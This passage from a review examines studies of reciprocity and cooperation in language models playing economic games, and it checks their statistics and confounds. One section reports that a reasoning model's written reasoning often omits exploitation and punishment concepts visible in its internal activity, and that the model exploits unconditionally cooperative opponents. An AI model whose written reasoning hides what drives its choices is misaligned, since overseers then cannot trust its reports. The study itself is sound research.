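Leng and Yuan's design is best at ruling out future rewards as an explanation, because the model's choice ends the game. Their main prompts also describe A's conduct through payoffs instead of words such as "helped". Their sensitivity checks vary the incentives, the persona, the temperature and whether the model reasons step by step. None of them tests how the model responds to an unequal start that nobody chose, or to a move that chance made for A. Inequality therefore remains a serious rival explanation for their direct scores, though not for the 48 indirect scenarios in which A earned the same either way. To check whether the models understand the game, Leng and Yuan code what the models write about it in their reasoning.

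The studies of repeated games have different gaps. Under the usual payoffs, a player whose partner has just exploited it is five points behind, so inequality could also explain its next defection. Affonso's games and those of Jung and colleagues allow a final-round test, but Tewolde and colleagues' games do not, because they end at random. Jung and colleagues' anonymous trials also address reputation, although their option labels are loaded. Akata and colleagues came closest to an intention control when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Fontana and colleagues criticise that study and others for assuming that models understand the rules, but their own prompt tells the model to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run", which gives it a direct reason to treat cooperation as an investment.

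| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model evens up the totals | The same response when the experimenter creates the gap | Matched starting balances with no move by A, as in Cox's game C |
| The model reacts to the outcome, whether or not A intended it | The same response when chance makes A's move | A coin or dice with the same payoffs and the same stated frequencies |
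| The model is investing in later rounds | A smaller response in the last round or with a partner it won't meet again | A single anonymous choice, or one history shown with and without rounds to come |
| The model echoes loaded words | A response that follows the verb when the payoffs stay the same | Neutral wording, with words and payoffs varied separately |
| The model has misread the rules or the history | Wrong answers about payoffs, past moves or the current round | Comprehension questions in a separate copy of the prompt |

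## What models have done after being helped or harmed

Leng and Yuan found reciprocity in seven of their eight models. These seven made the prosocial choice more often after Person A had behaved well than after A had behaved badly, whether A's move had affected the model or someone else. Mistral 7B's choices did not differ significantly between the two histories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the highest reciprocity scores, and the LLaMA models and Mixtral scored lower, at up to 20 percentage points. If repeated runs of a scenario add no information, the interval around such a score is roughly 11 points either way, so a score of 20 would be clearly above zero but a score of 10 would not.

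GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral responded about as strongly to harm done to others as to harm done to themselves. Leng and Yuan contrast this with people, who usually care more about how others have treated them personally. They suggest that training made the models more neutral but don't test this.

A preference for equal totals can't explain why the two scores are similar. A model that always chose the option that brought its total points closest to A's would score 100 in the direct version but only about 12 as a witness who starts with no points, because A's earlier choice then rarely changes which option does this. Copying the number of A's option could explain the similar scores, provided that both prompts number the options in the same way.

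### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso tested many more models, 25 from seven companies, in 38 games. The results on reciprocity come from ten "cooperation games": four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players contribute to a common fund, and one each about a shared bill, a shared resource and a crowded bar. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

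| Model | All rounds | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
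| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When a partner had just defected, 21 of the 25 models cooperated less than 12 percent of the time. The models differed much more in how often they returned a partner's cooperation, from 2 percent of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 93 percent for Opus 4.6.

GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to its partners at all. The prompt stated the number of rounds, and a purely self-interested player would defect in every round of such a game, so this may not be a sign that the model is indifferent to how others treat it. Affonso sorts rounds by the partner's last move alone, so the large gaps for models such as Opus 4.6 include persistence as well as reciprocity.

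LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after a cooperation. Affonso calls this pattern "anti-reciprocal" and warns that partners could exploit it by defecting. But a model whose choices don't depend on its partners' moves could produce the same pattern when a researcher pools results from different games. Suppose such a model cooperates 30 percent of the time in one game, where partners cooperate 20 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the time in another, where partners cooperate 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of rounds from each game, its pooled cooperation rates are 15 percent after a cooperation and 23 percent after a defection, close to LLaMA's actual figures. Separate rates for each game would show whether LLaMA cooperates more after a defection within the same game.

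Pooling also mixes different kinds of good and bad behaviour. In the harshest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 7 points and the other player gets none. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating, so a defection in this game isn't clearly bad treatment. In the bar game, where going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 percent of players go, it's hard to say which choice is cooperative.

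### How much depends on the partners

According to Affonso's methods section, only 16 of the 25 models played one another, although the opening figure describes all 25 as doing so. These 16, most of them cheaper models, played each other five times in every game and also played scripted opponents. The other nine, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each script in each game.

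The overall cooperation rates are hard to compare because the models' partners cooperated at different rates. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50 percent. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less often when its partners cooperate less often.

The published counts allow a rough correction. In rounds 2 to 10, Opus 4.6 faced 469 cooperations and 179 defections, while Haiku faced 2,382 and 2,370. Each model's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates after the two moves, so we can keep Haiku's own rates and apply the weights from Opus's games:

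(469/648) × 68.5 + (179/648) × 5.1 = 51.0 percent

| | Share of rounds after a cooperation | Overall cooperation, rounds 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 as measured | 72% | 68.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 as measured | 50% | 36.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus's partner moves | 72% | 51.0% |
| Opus 4.6 with Haiku's partner moves | 50% | 48.8% |

The correction reduces the 31.5-point gap by about 14 points. Applying Haiku's weights to Opus instead would reduce it by almost 20. Depending on which weights are used, between 12 and 17 points remain, mostly because Opus returned cooperation more reliably.

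Either correction may remove too much. Some scripts copy the model's last move, so Opus's cooperation helped produce the cooperative moves it then faced. The correction also assumes that Haiku would respond to a script's cooperation as it did to cooperation from other models. A better test would compare the two models only in games against the same scripts. Haiku also played the scripts, and Affonso has published the data.

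The number of trials is also unclear. The first part of the study should contain about 54,560 trials and the second about 3,300, or 57,860 in total, but the paper reports 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to 47,969 and 3,937, so the first part is about 6,600 trials short and the second has several hundred too many. Unreadable answers can't explain the shortfall, because Affonso puts them below 1 percent. The nine script-only models should all have played the same games, yet the number of cooperation games ranges from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the missing games involved particular scripts, the comparison between these models is affected too.

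### Rewarding cooperation or withdrawing it

The first round can serve as a rough no-history control, because neither player has moved yet. Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of all 72 of its games. It cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Splitting the gap as before gives a reward of −7 points and a punishment of 95.5 points, so the model started out cooperative and almost always stopped when its partner defected.

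Opus 4.6 cooperated 100 percent of the time in the first round, so it could not have shown a positive reward (a higher cooperation rate after a partner's cooperation). Other models could have, but Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 12.8 percent in the first round to 12.5 percent after a partner's cooperation, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 86.9 to 77.5 percent. Of the nine models with published first-round rates, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was higher after a partner's cooperation, by 0.3 percentage points.

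The last round lowers some of these rates because several models always defected in it. If partners cooperated about as often late in the game as they did overall, leaving out that round would raise the rate of cooperating after a partner cooperated to about 87 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 71 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate would then equal its first-round rate, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be about 8 points above its own, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have rewarded cooperation a little.

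This pattern resembles the "concern withdrawal" that Charness and Rabin found in people, who stopped making sacrifices for someone selfish but did not make more for someone kind. The resemblance is loose because cooperating in the first round can also be a way to earn more in the nine rounds that follow, whereas the people in those experiments made a single final choice.

### The last round

Affonso's models played games with a known last round. The table shows how often some of them cooperated at the start and end.

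| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 reciprocated for most of the game but almost never cooperated in the final round, when cooperation could no longer bring a reward. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated for the sake of rewards in later rounds, since it cooperated in more than half its games in round 9 and in none of the 61 in round 10. GPT-4.1 cooperated in only one of its 68 final rounds.

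Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of its 72 final rounds, when it had nothing more to gain by cooperating. Affonso suggests that some Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself. But Opus's cooperation was still conditional. According to the published counts, it cooperated only eight times over all rounds after a partner defected, so at least 33 of the 41 final-round cooperations must have followed a partner's cooperation.

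That is better evidence of reciprocity than anything in the earlier rounds, but it has two other possible explanations. Opus may have been repeating its previous move, since its rates in rounds 9 and 10 are almost identical. It may also have failed to infer that the last round is different, as Affonso acknowledges. Giving the model the same record with and without further rounds to come would test the second explanation.

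Opus's final-round cooperation rate is also hard to compare with the human rate. Affonso cites studies in which people cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Opus's rate is several times higher, but some of its opponents were scripts that always cooperate, which no self-interested human partner would do in the last round. A model that plays tit-for-tat to the end will cooperate more often if more of its opponents are still cooperating. A fair comparison would have people and models play against the same scripts.

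Affonso's other human benchmark is less suitable. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once, which is near the middle of the range for the 25 models. But the models played ten rounds, and repetition gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate.

### Grudges and tit-for-tat

Affonso also sorts the models into types. A "strict reciprocator", which Affonso likens to tit-for-tat, cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after a cooperation and less than 10 percent after a defection. A "grudge-holder", which he likens to grim trigger, also cooperates more than 60 percent of the time after a cooperation, but less than 3 percent after a defection. Affonso classes the three Gemini 3 models in the study as grudge-holders and all six Claude models as strict reciprocators.

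These two strategies always defect in the round after the partner defects, so the rate after a defection can't distinguish them. They differ only when the partner starts cooperating again, as in the last row below.

| Partner's moves so far | Tit-for-tat's next move | Grim trigger's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

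A grudge would therefore lower the rate after a cooperation and leave the rate after a defection at zero. Gemini 3 Pro's rate after a cooperation is 15 points lower than Opus 4.6's, but leaving out Gemini's last round, in which it always defected, removes about 10 of those points.

Very few choices also separate grudge-holders from strict reciprocators. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 5 of 181 defections and counts as a grudge-holder, while Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated after 7 of 172 and counts as a strict reciprocator. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 3 of 195, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper's table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

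Games against the "defect once" script, which defects only in round 1, would distinguish permanent retaliation from tit-for-tat. A model that retaliates permanently would defect for the rest of the game, and one that plays tit-for-tat would defect only in round 2.

### Changes from one version to the next

Cooperation changed a lot between some generations of models. The fairest comparisons are between the smaller models that played the same opponents.

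| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0), 28.5% (Gemini 2.5), 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Both OpenAI lines became less cooperative, and Google's became more cooperative. Cooperation fell eightfold within OpenAI's Mini line. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall for OpenAI, but that figure compares a Mini model with a Nano one. The defection rate nearly doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50 to 94 percent. The paper is therefore wrong to warn that a firm replacing the first with the second would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently".

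The larger models show no such trends. Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation fell from 53.7 percent in GPT-4.1 to 23.0 percent in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 percent in GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7 percent. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time. So a company's past models are a poor guide to its next one, and even a minor update can change the result. All 25 tested models now have newer successors, and these scores should not be applied to current systems.

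Affonso concludes that the company that made a model is the best predictor of how much it cooperates, but the evidence is weak. Grouping the 25 cooperation rates by company accounts for about 40 percent of their variance, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Dividing the models into two groups, those that played only against scripts and those that also played against other models, accounts for 36 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a random split. The script-only group also consists of larger and more expensive models, so the effects of company, size and opponents are hard to separate.

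### Generous and extortionate opponents

Jung and colleagues tested five small models with public parameters, three of them reasoning models and two ordinary chat models. Every model faced the same four scripted opponents, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each.

| Model | Type | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 53 points |
| DeepSeek R1 7B (distilled) | Reasoning | 33 points |
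| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | 2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chat | Close to zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Below zero |

Qwen3 and DeepSeek clearly treated the two kinds of opponent differently. Their games against extortionate scripts mostly ended in mutual defection, which earned them fewer points than cooperating would have. Llama 3.1, by contrast, was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner exploited it than after both players had cooperated, while Gemma was 14 percentage points less likely.

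Jung and colleagues conclude that chat models tend to be passive and easy to exploit, while reasoning models focus too much on short-term gains. Five models from different developers can't support that generalization, especially since Olmo, a reasoning model, responded about as little as the chat models. Affonso's results include closer comparisons. The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection was 63 points with extended reasoning turned off and 64 with it turned on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gaps were 43 and 44 points. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a smaller gap than its chat model V3 (28 against 46 points), mainly because R1 cooperated more often after a defection.

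Jung and colleagues found a larger effect when they added a reminder to the prompt that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The gap between how Qwen3 treated generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The paper's summary table shows a larger increase, from 29 to 80 points, because it compares the average for all three reasoning models without the reminder to what appears to be the result for Qwen3 alone with it.

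Since the prompt told the models to maximise their total score, the reminder may have helped Qwen3 pursue that goal rather than made it care more about how others behave. This does not as easily explain why Qwen3's cooperation with extortionate opponents still collapsed quickly with the reminder. Qwen3 was either punishing them or had not noticed that cooperating would raise its score.

In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, which provides the human comparison for these games, people cooperated less with extortionate opponents and kept cooperating with generous ones. Qwen3 and DeepSeek responded in the same direction, but we can't compare the size of the response between models and people because Jung and colleagues do not report a human score on their measure.

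### Responding to a reputation

In Jung and colleagues' reputation trials, the reasoning models and the chat models both cooperated more with strangers who had cooperated with others in the past. Cooperation was higher with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the chat models. The chat models responded to a written reputation even though they had hardly responded to their partner's conduct over 30 rounds. This may be because the reputation prompt summarises the other player's behaviour in a single score, while in a long game the model has to work it out from the record.

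Cooperation rose by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the chat models when they were told that future opponents would see their choice. The stranger's reputation had a much larger effect, so most of the response to it does not seem to depend on whether the model's own reputation is at stake. In the anonymous trials, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score of +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when future opponents won't see the choice, but they describe the deviation as small, and it may be due to chance.

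They also placed five copies of a model in an anonymous group, where every pair played ten rounds. In some groups, they told two of the five to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. The other three copies cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but not if they were chat models. The reasoning models had also responded more to their partners in the two-player games.

### When the partner won't return

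Tewolde and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much cooperation depends on future rewards, because they gave the same six models the same games with and without later rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The average payoff across all players is therefore 1 plus their average cooperation rate, so we can calculate cooperation rates from the published payoffs.

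| Setting | Average payoff | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1.10 | 10% |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 1.77 | 77% |
| A new partner each round, with a short record | 1.41 | 41% |
| A new partner each round, with a longer record | 1.36 | 36% |

Most of the cooperation in the single round came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, almost always defected. When the six models played many rounds with the same partner, they cooperated 77 percent of the time overall. Even if GPT-4o cooperated in every one of those rounds, the five newer models must have averaged at least 72 percent. Nearly all of their cooperation therefore depended on playing the same partner again.

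This result depends heavily on the prompt, which told the models to maximise their own points. A model that followed that instruction would defect in a single round whatever its social preferences were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single round but cooperated in 32 percent of Affonso's final rounds, where the sample prompt gives the payoffs but no goal. The two settings also differ in other ways, such as the nine rounds that precede Affonso's final one.

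When partners changed every round, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against players who had defected in their previous round. They also cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record yet. This again suggests that models withdraw cooperation after bad behaviour more than they reward good behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because players lack a record only in the first round, when every model still has its own reputation to build.

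Direct reciprocity supported much more cooperation here than indirect reciprocity did, whereas several models in Leng and Yuan's tests responded about equally to both. The two sets of games differ in their goals and incentives. A selfish player in a repeated game can protect its future payoff by treating its partner well, but it gains less from treating a stranger well if future partners may ignore its record. In Leng and Yuan's games, a model can't gain anything from either form of reciprocity.

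The human evidence is also mixed. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which people tended to give more in an indirect setting than in a direct one, the reverse of the human pattern that Leng and Yuan describe. But the people in that experiment had received help and could pass it on to someone new, whereas the models responded to strangers based on how those strangers had treated others.

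## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

When a model shares less after another player's selfish move, it may be retaliating, evening up the totals or repeating a label, and its choices often fit all three explanations. Many models write out some reasoning before they choose, and researchers can search it for clues about the motive. A sentence such as "Person A was fair to me, so I will be fair in return" suggests reciprocity, while "this leaves us with equal totals" suggests a dislike of inequality.

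The model has to write its reasoning before its answer, because an explanation written afterwards can't influence the choice. Even then, the reasoning may be a poor account of the choice. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

### Labelling each sentence

Leng and Yuan wrote a codebook of values from the economics literature, such as altruism, fairness and self-interest, with a definition and an example of each. GPT-4o, which was not one of the eight models they tested, gave every sentence of reasoning exactly one label. It labelled sentences that only repeated the instructions as "understanding". Leng and Yuan refined the process until the labels matched those of human coders, and a research assistant checked 100 of the labelled explanations.

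The invented explanation below shows how this works.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "I can choose B1 or B2." | Understanding |
| "B2 would give me 200 more points." | Self-interest |
| "Person A gave up points for me, so I should return the favour." | Positive reciprocity |

Some labels may not identify a value. The codebook defines altruism as concern for others above oneself, but its example, "By choosing B1, A will get more in their payoff," states a payoff without expressing concern for A. A model that lists every payoff before choosing could therefore get both the altruism and self-interest labels, regardless of its preferences. This may partly explain why the self-interest label is so common in the baseline games, where it appears in essentially every explanation by LLaMA 3 8B.

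### Predicting choices from the labels

Leng and Yuan then trained a machine-learning program to predict whether a model would make the prosocial choice. The program's inputs were the payoffs and a list of the values the model's explanation mentioned. The table shows how often its predictions were correct for payoff combinations outside its training data.

| Model | Baseline | With group membership | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
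|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 84.9% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 97.8% | 96.7% | 77.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 90.2% | 86.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 82.5% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 91.5% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 95.8% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.9% | 84.1% | 74.5% | 85.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.4% | 88.4% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

Leng and Yuan say that most of these figures exceed 90 percent, but only 9 of the 32 do, and none of those 9 is for direct reciprocity. They conclude that the reasoning is meaningful and relevant to the final choice.

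High accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model makes the prosocial choice 80 percent of the time, a program can reach 80 percent accuracy by always predicting that choice. Leng and Yuan therefore also measure how often the program rates a random prosocial answer as more likely to be prosocial than a random selfish one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and their program scores between 80 and 97 percent in the reciprocity games.

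The larger problem is that the program also receives the payoffs, so it could predict a consistently selfish model's choices from those alone, even if the model's explanations were meaningless. To find out what the explanations add, researchers would need to compare this program with one given only the payoffs. For reciprocity, they should also add A's earlier move, which is not among the listed inputs. If adding it improved the predictions, that move would be affecting the choice in a way the labels miss.

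### What mentioning a value adds

Leng and Yuan's regression comes closer to separating the words from the payoffs:

chance of a prosocial choice = φ₁ × (mentions fairness) + φ₂ × (mentions self-interest) + … + a constant for each prompt

Each "mentions" term is 1 if the value appears in the explanation and 0 otherwise. The constant captures everything that is the same in all runs of a prompt, including the payoffs and A's move. Suppose a model mentions fairness in two of a prompt's five runs and shares in both, but shares in only one of the other three. For that prompt, the sharing rate is 100 − 33 = 67 percentage points higher when the model mentions fairness. The coefficient φ₁ averages such differences over many prompts while adjusting for the other values.

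| Value mentioned | Game | Change in prosocial choices | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | Baseline | About +30 points | Both GPT and both LLaMA 3 models |
| Self-interest | Baseline | −15 to −25 points | Both GPT models |
| Competition | Baseline | −21 to −25 points | Three LLaMA models and Mistral 7B |
| Self-interest | Direct reciprocity | −9 to −28 points | Reported as consistent across models |
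| Positive reciprocity | Direct reciprocity | +16 to +42 points | All except GPT-4 |
| Negative reciprocity | Direct reciprocity | −17 to −20 points | GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B |
| Positive reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity | +19 to +41 points | LLaMA models |
| Positive reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity | +17 to +18 points | GPT-4 and Mistral 7B |

GPT-4 had one of the highest reciprocity scores, yet mentioning positive reciprocity did not raise its prosocial choices in the direct games. This may be because the regression compares runs of the same prompt, which all have the same history. If GPT-4 mentioned positive reciprocity after every good move and never after a bad one, no prompt would have runs both with and without the mention, and the regression could not estimate its effect.

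These coefficients therefore don't explain a reciprocity score unless researchers also know how much the history changes what the model mentions. Suppose a model mentions positive reciprocity in 70 percent of explanations after a good move and 10 percent after a bad one, and a mention is associated with a 30-point higher chance of a prosocial choice. The 60-point difference in mentions would account for 0.6 × 30 = 18 points of the score, provided that the mention causes the change in the choice.

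### Whether the link is causal

Leng and Yuan argue that a model's mention of fairness in its written reasoning affects its choice. Runs with the same prompt differ only because of random sampling, so they treat the link between a mention and a choice as causal. They are right that the sampled text as a whole can affect the choice, but this does not show that the sentence about fairness does, because something earlier in the text may have led to both.

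In the invented example below, half of 100 runs happen to open with a generous phrase and half with a calculating one. Mentioning fairness has no effect in either group.

| Opening | Prosocial choices when the model mentions fairness | Prosocial choices when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Calculating | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All runs | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

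The regression would credit fairness with 36 points that come entirely from the opening.

A model's choice may also be fixed before its reasoning mentions a value. "To maximise our total, I choose B2" would count as a mention of social welfare, but it mostly states the decision. Leng and Yuan's diagrams of GPT-4's reasoning, based on 200 runs of a prompt at temperature 1, suggest that the last value before the answer is especially informative, but that is also where the reasoning is most likely to be stating a choice already made.

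A better test would change the reasoning directly. The researcher could stop the model partway through its reasoning, add a sentence about fairness in a random half of the runs and a neutral sentence in the other half, and let it finish. Any systematic difference in choices between the two halves would come from the added sentence. The result might not apply to sentences the model would rarely write by itself.

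### Kind opponents who never retaliate

Written reasoning can also show what a model has concluded about the other player. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector). The researchers showed the model up to ten recent rounds, told it there was a 70 percent chance of another round, and asked which action best served its "long-run interest".

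Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in two multiple-choice questions, what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. The table shows the average probability of defecting against four of the opponents, calculated from their results.

| Opponent | Before any reasoning | After all the reasoning |
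|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Moves at random | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% |

The model almost never identified the opponent that always cooperates before reasoning, but did so 88 percent of the time afterwards. In round 14 of one game, the model's probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences of it becoming confident that this opponent would cooperate unconditionally.

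The same change took place over whole games. Against this opponent, the model's probability of defecting averaged 60 percent in rounds 1 to 10, 92 percent in rounds 11 to 20 and 98 percent in rounds 21 to 30. In those last ten rounds, it was only 73 percent against tit-for-tat, which punishes defection. A longer record of kindness made the model less cooperative because the record showed that it could defect without losing anything later.

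A model may defect against kind opponents because they are easy to exploit, and against hostile ones to protect itself. Its reciprocity score could then be close to zero even though it pays close attention to how others behave. Researchers who write game histories should therefore check whether each history shows the other player staying kind after the model has defected. If the model has always cooperated, its record against tit-for-tat is the same as its record against an opponent that always cooperates.

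This experiment provides little evidence about social preferences, because the model was prompted to serve its own interest, and defecting against an opponent that always cooperates does that. The result also comes from one small model. Running the same games without that instruction would show whether the model exploits cooperative opponents by default.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model's belief about an opponent that always cooperates typically settled 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of move settled only at 98 percent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. These results make it less likely that the text only justified a decision the model had already made. By contrast, in earlier work they cite by Lanham and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, reasoning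 models settled on an answer early, and the rest of the text had little effect.

The researchers also removed individual sentences and measured how much the model's predictions for the following sentences changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they altered the text. But the test measures the effect on later wording, not on the final choice, and it leaves in place later sentences that the removed one may already have influenced.

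More reasoning did not always help. In 95 percent of the rounds against tit-for-tat that the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning. A researcher who picked out only the sentence that identified tit-for-tat would misunderstand why the model then defected.

The written reasoning also seems incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is likely to produce from its internal activity. Words related to exploitation appeared among the top 20 candidates at some point but never in the written reasoning in 74 percent of rounds, and words related to punishment did so in 71 percent. This is a lenient test, because a word had to appear among the 20 candidates only once in a long text. The researchers also did not test whether suppressing these concepts would change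 the model's choice. Still, the absence of a word such as "punish" from an explanation is weak evidence that punishment played no part in the choice.

Researchers can run a simpler check without access to the model's internals. They can change a detail that should not matter, such as the label on A's option, and see whether the choice changes. If it does, but the explanations mention only fairness, the written reasoning leaves out part of the cause.

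### When reasoning makes models less cooperative

Reasoning can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested this with GPT-4o in a public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a shared fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally among the four. A player who contributes loses 50 points overall and gives each of the others 50.

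GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs when it answered without written steps, but in only 33 percent of runs when it had to write 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again reduced contributions by 58 percent, to about 40 percent of runs. That request may imply that the first answer was wrong, so a fair comparison would also include a neutral request to answer again. In one example with five steps, the last step was about maximising self-interest, although the prompt had not set that goal.

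They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 runs for each game. Three of the six games measure punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model states the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back, and can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to someone who has taken points from another person. The table covers the public goods game and the last two punishment games. Each cell gives the rate without reasoning, then with it.

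| Models compared | Contributes to the fund | Punishes harm to itself | Punishes harm to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 99% → 93% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off and on | 64% → 0% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

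Contributions, gifts in the dictator game, and punishment of a partner who gave nothing fell in all five comparisons. But in the DeepSeek and Claude comparisons, punishment for harm to someone else rose slightly, as did the lowest offer the models would accept in the ultimatum game. So the abstract's claim that reasoning consistently reduces the enforcement of norms is too strong.

The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the most informative because each tests the same model with reasoning on and off. The other three compare separately released models, which may differ in other ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning reduced cooperation from 100 to 96 percent in Claude, but from 100 to 0 percent in Qwen.

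The two punishment games in the table do not produce reciprocity scores, because the model never has the option to punish a partner who has treated it well. Other motives could also explain the punishment. In Li and Shirado's prompt, the model has 50 points and the partner has 200 after the partner fails to give. Punishing narrows the gap from 150 to 126, so a model that dislikes inequality would have a reason to punish. The prompts also describe future interaction as uncertain, so the model may cooperate to gain more in later rounds.

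In a third experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. These figures appear to exclude the points the players started with. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players can add at most 4,000 over ten rounds. The contribution rate was therefore about 98 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for o1. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 somewhat more, so both seem to have responded to the other players' behaviour.

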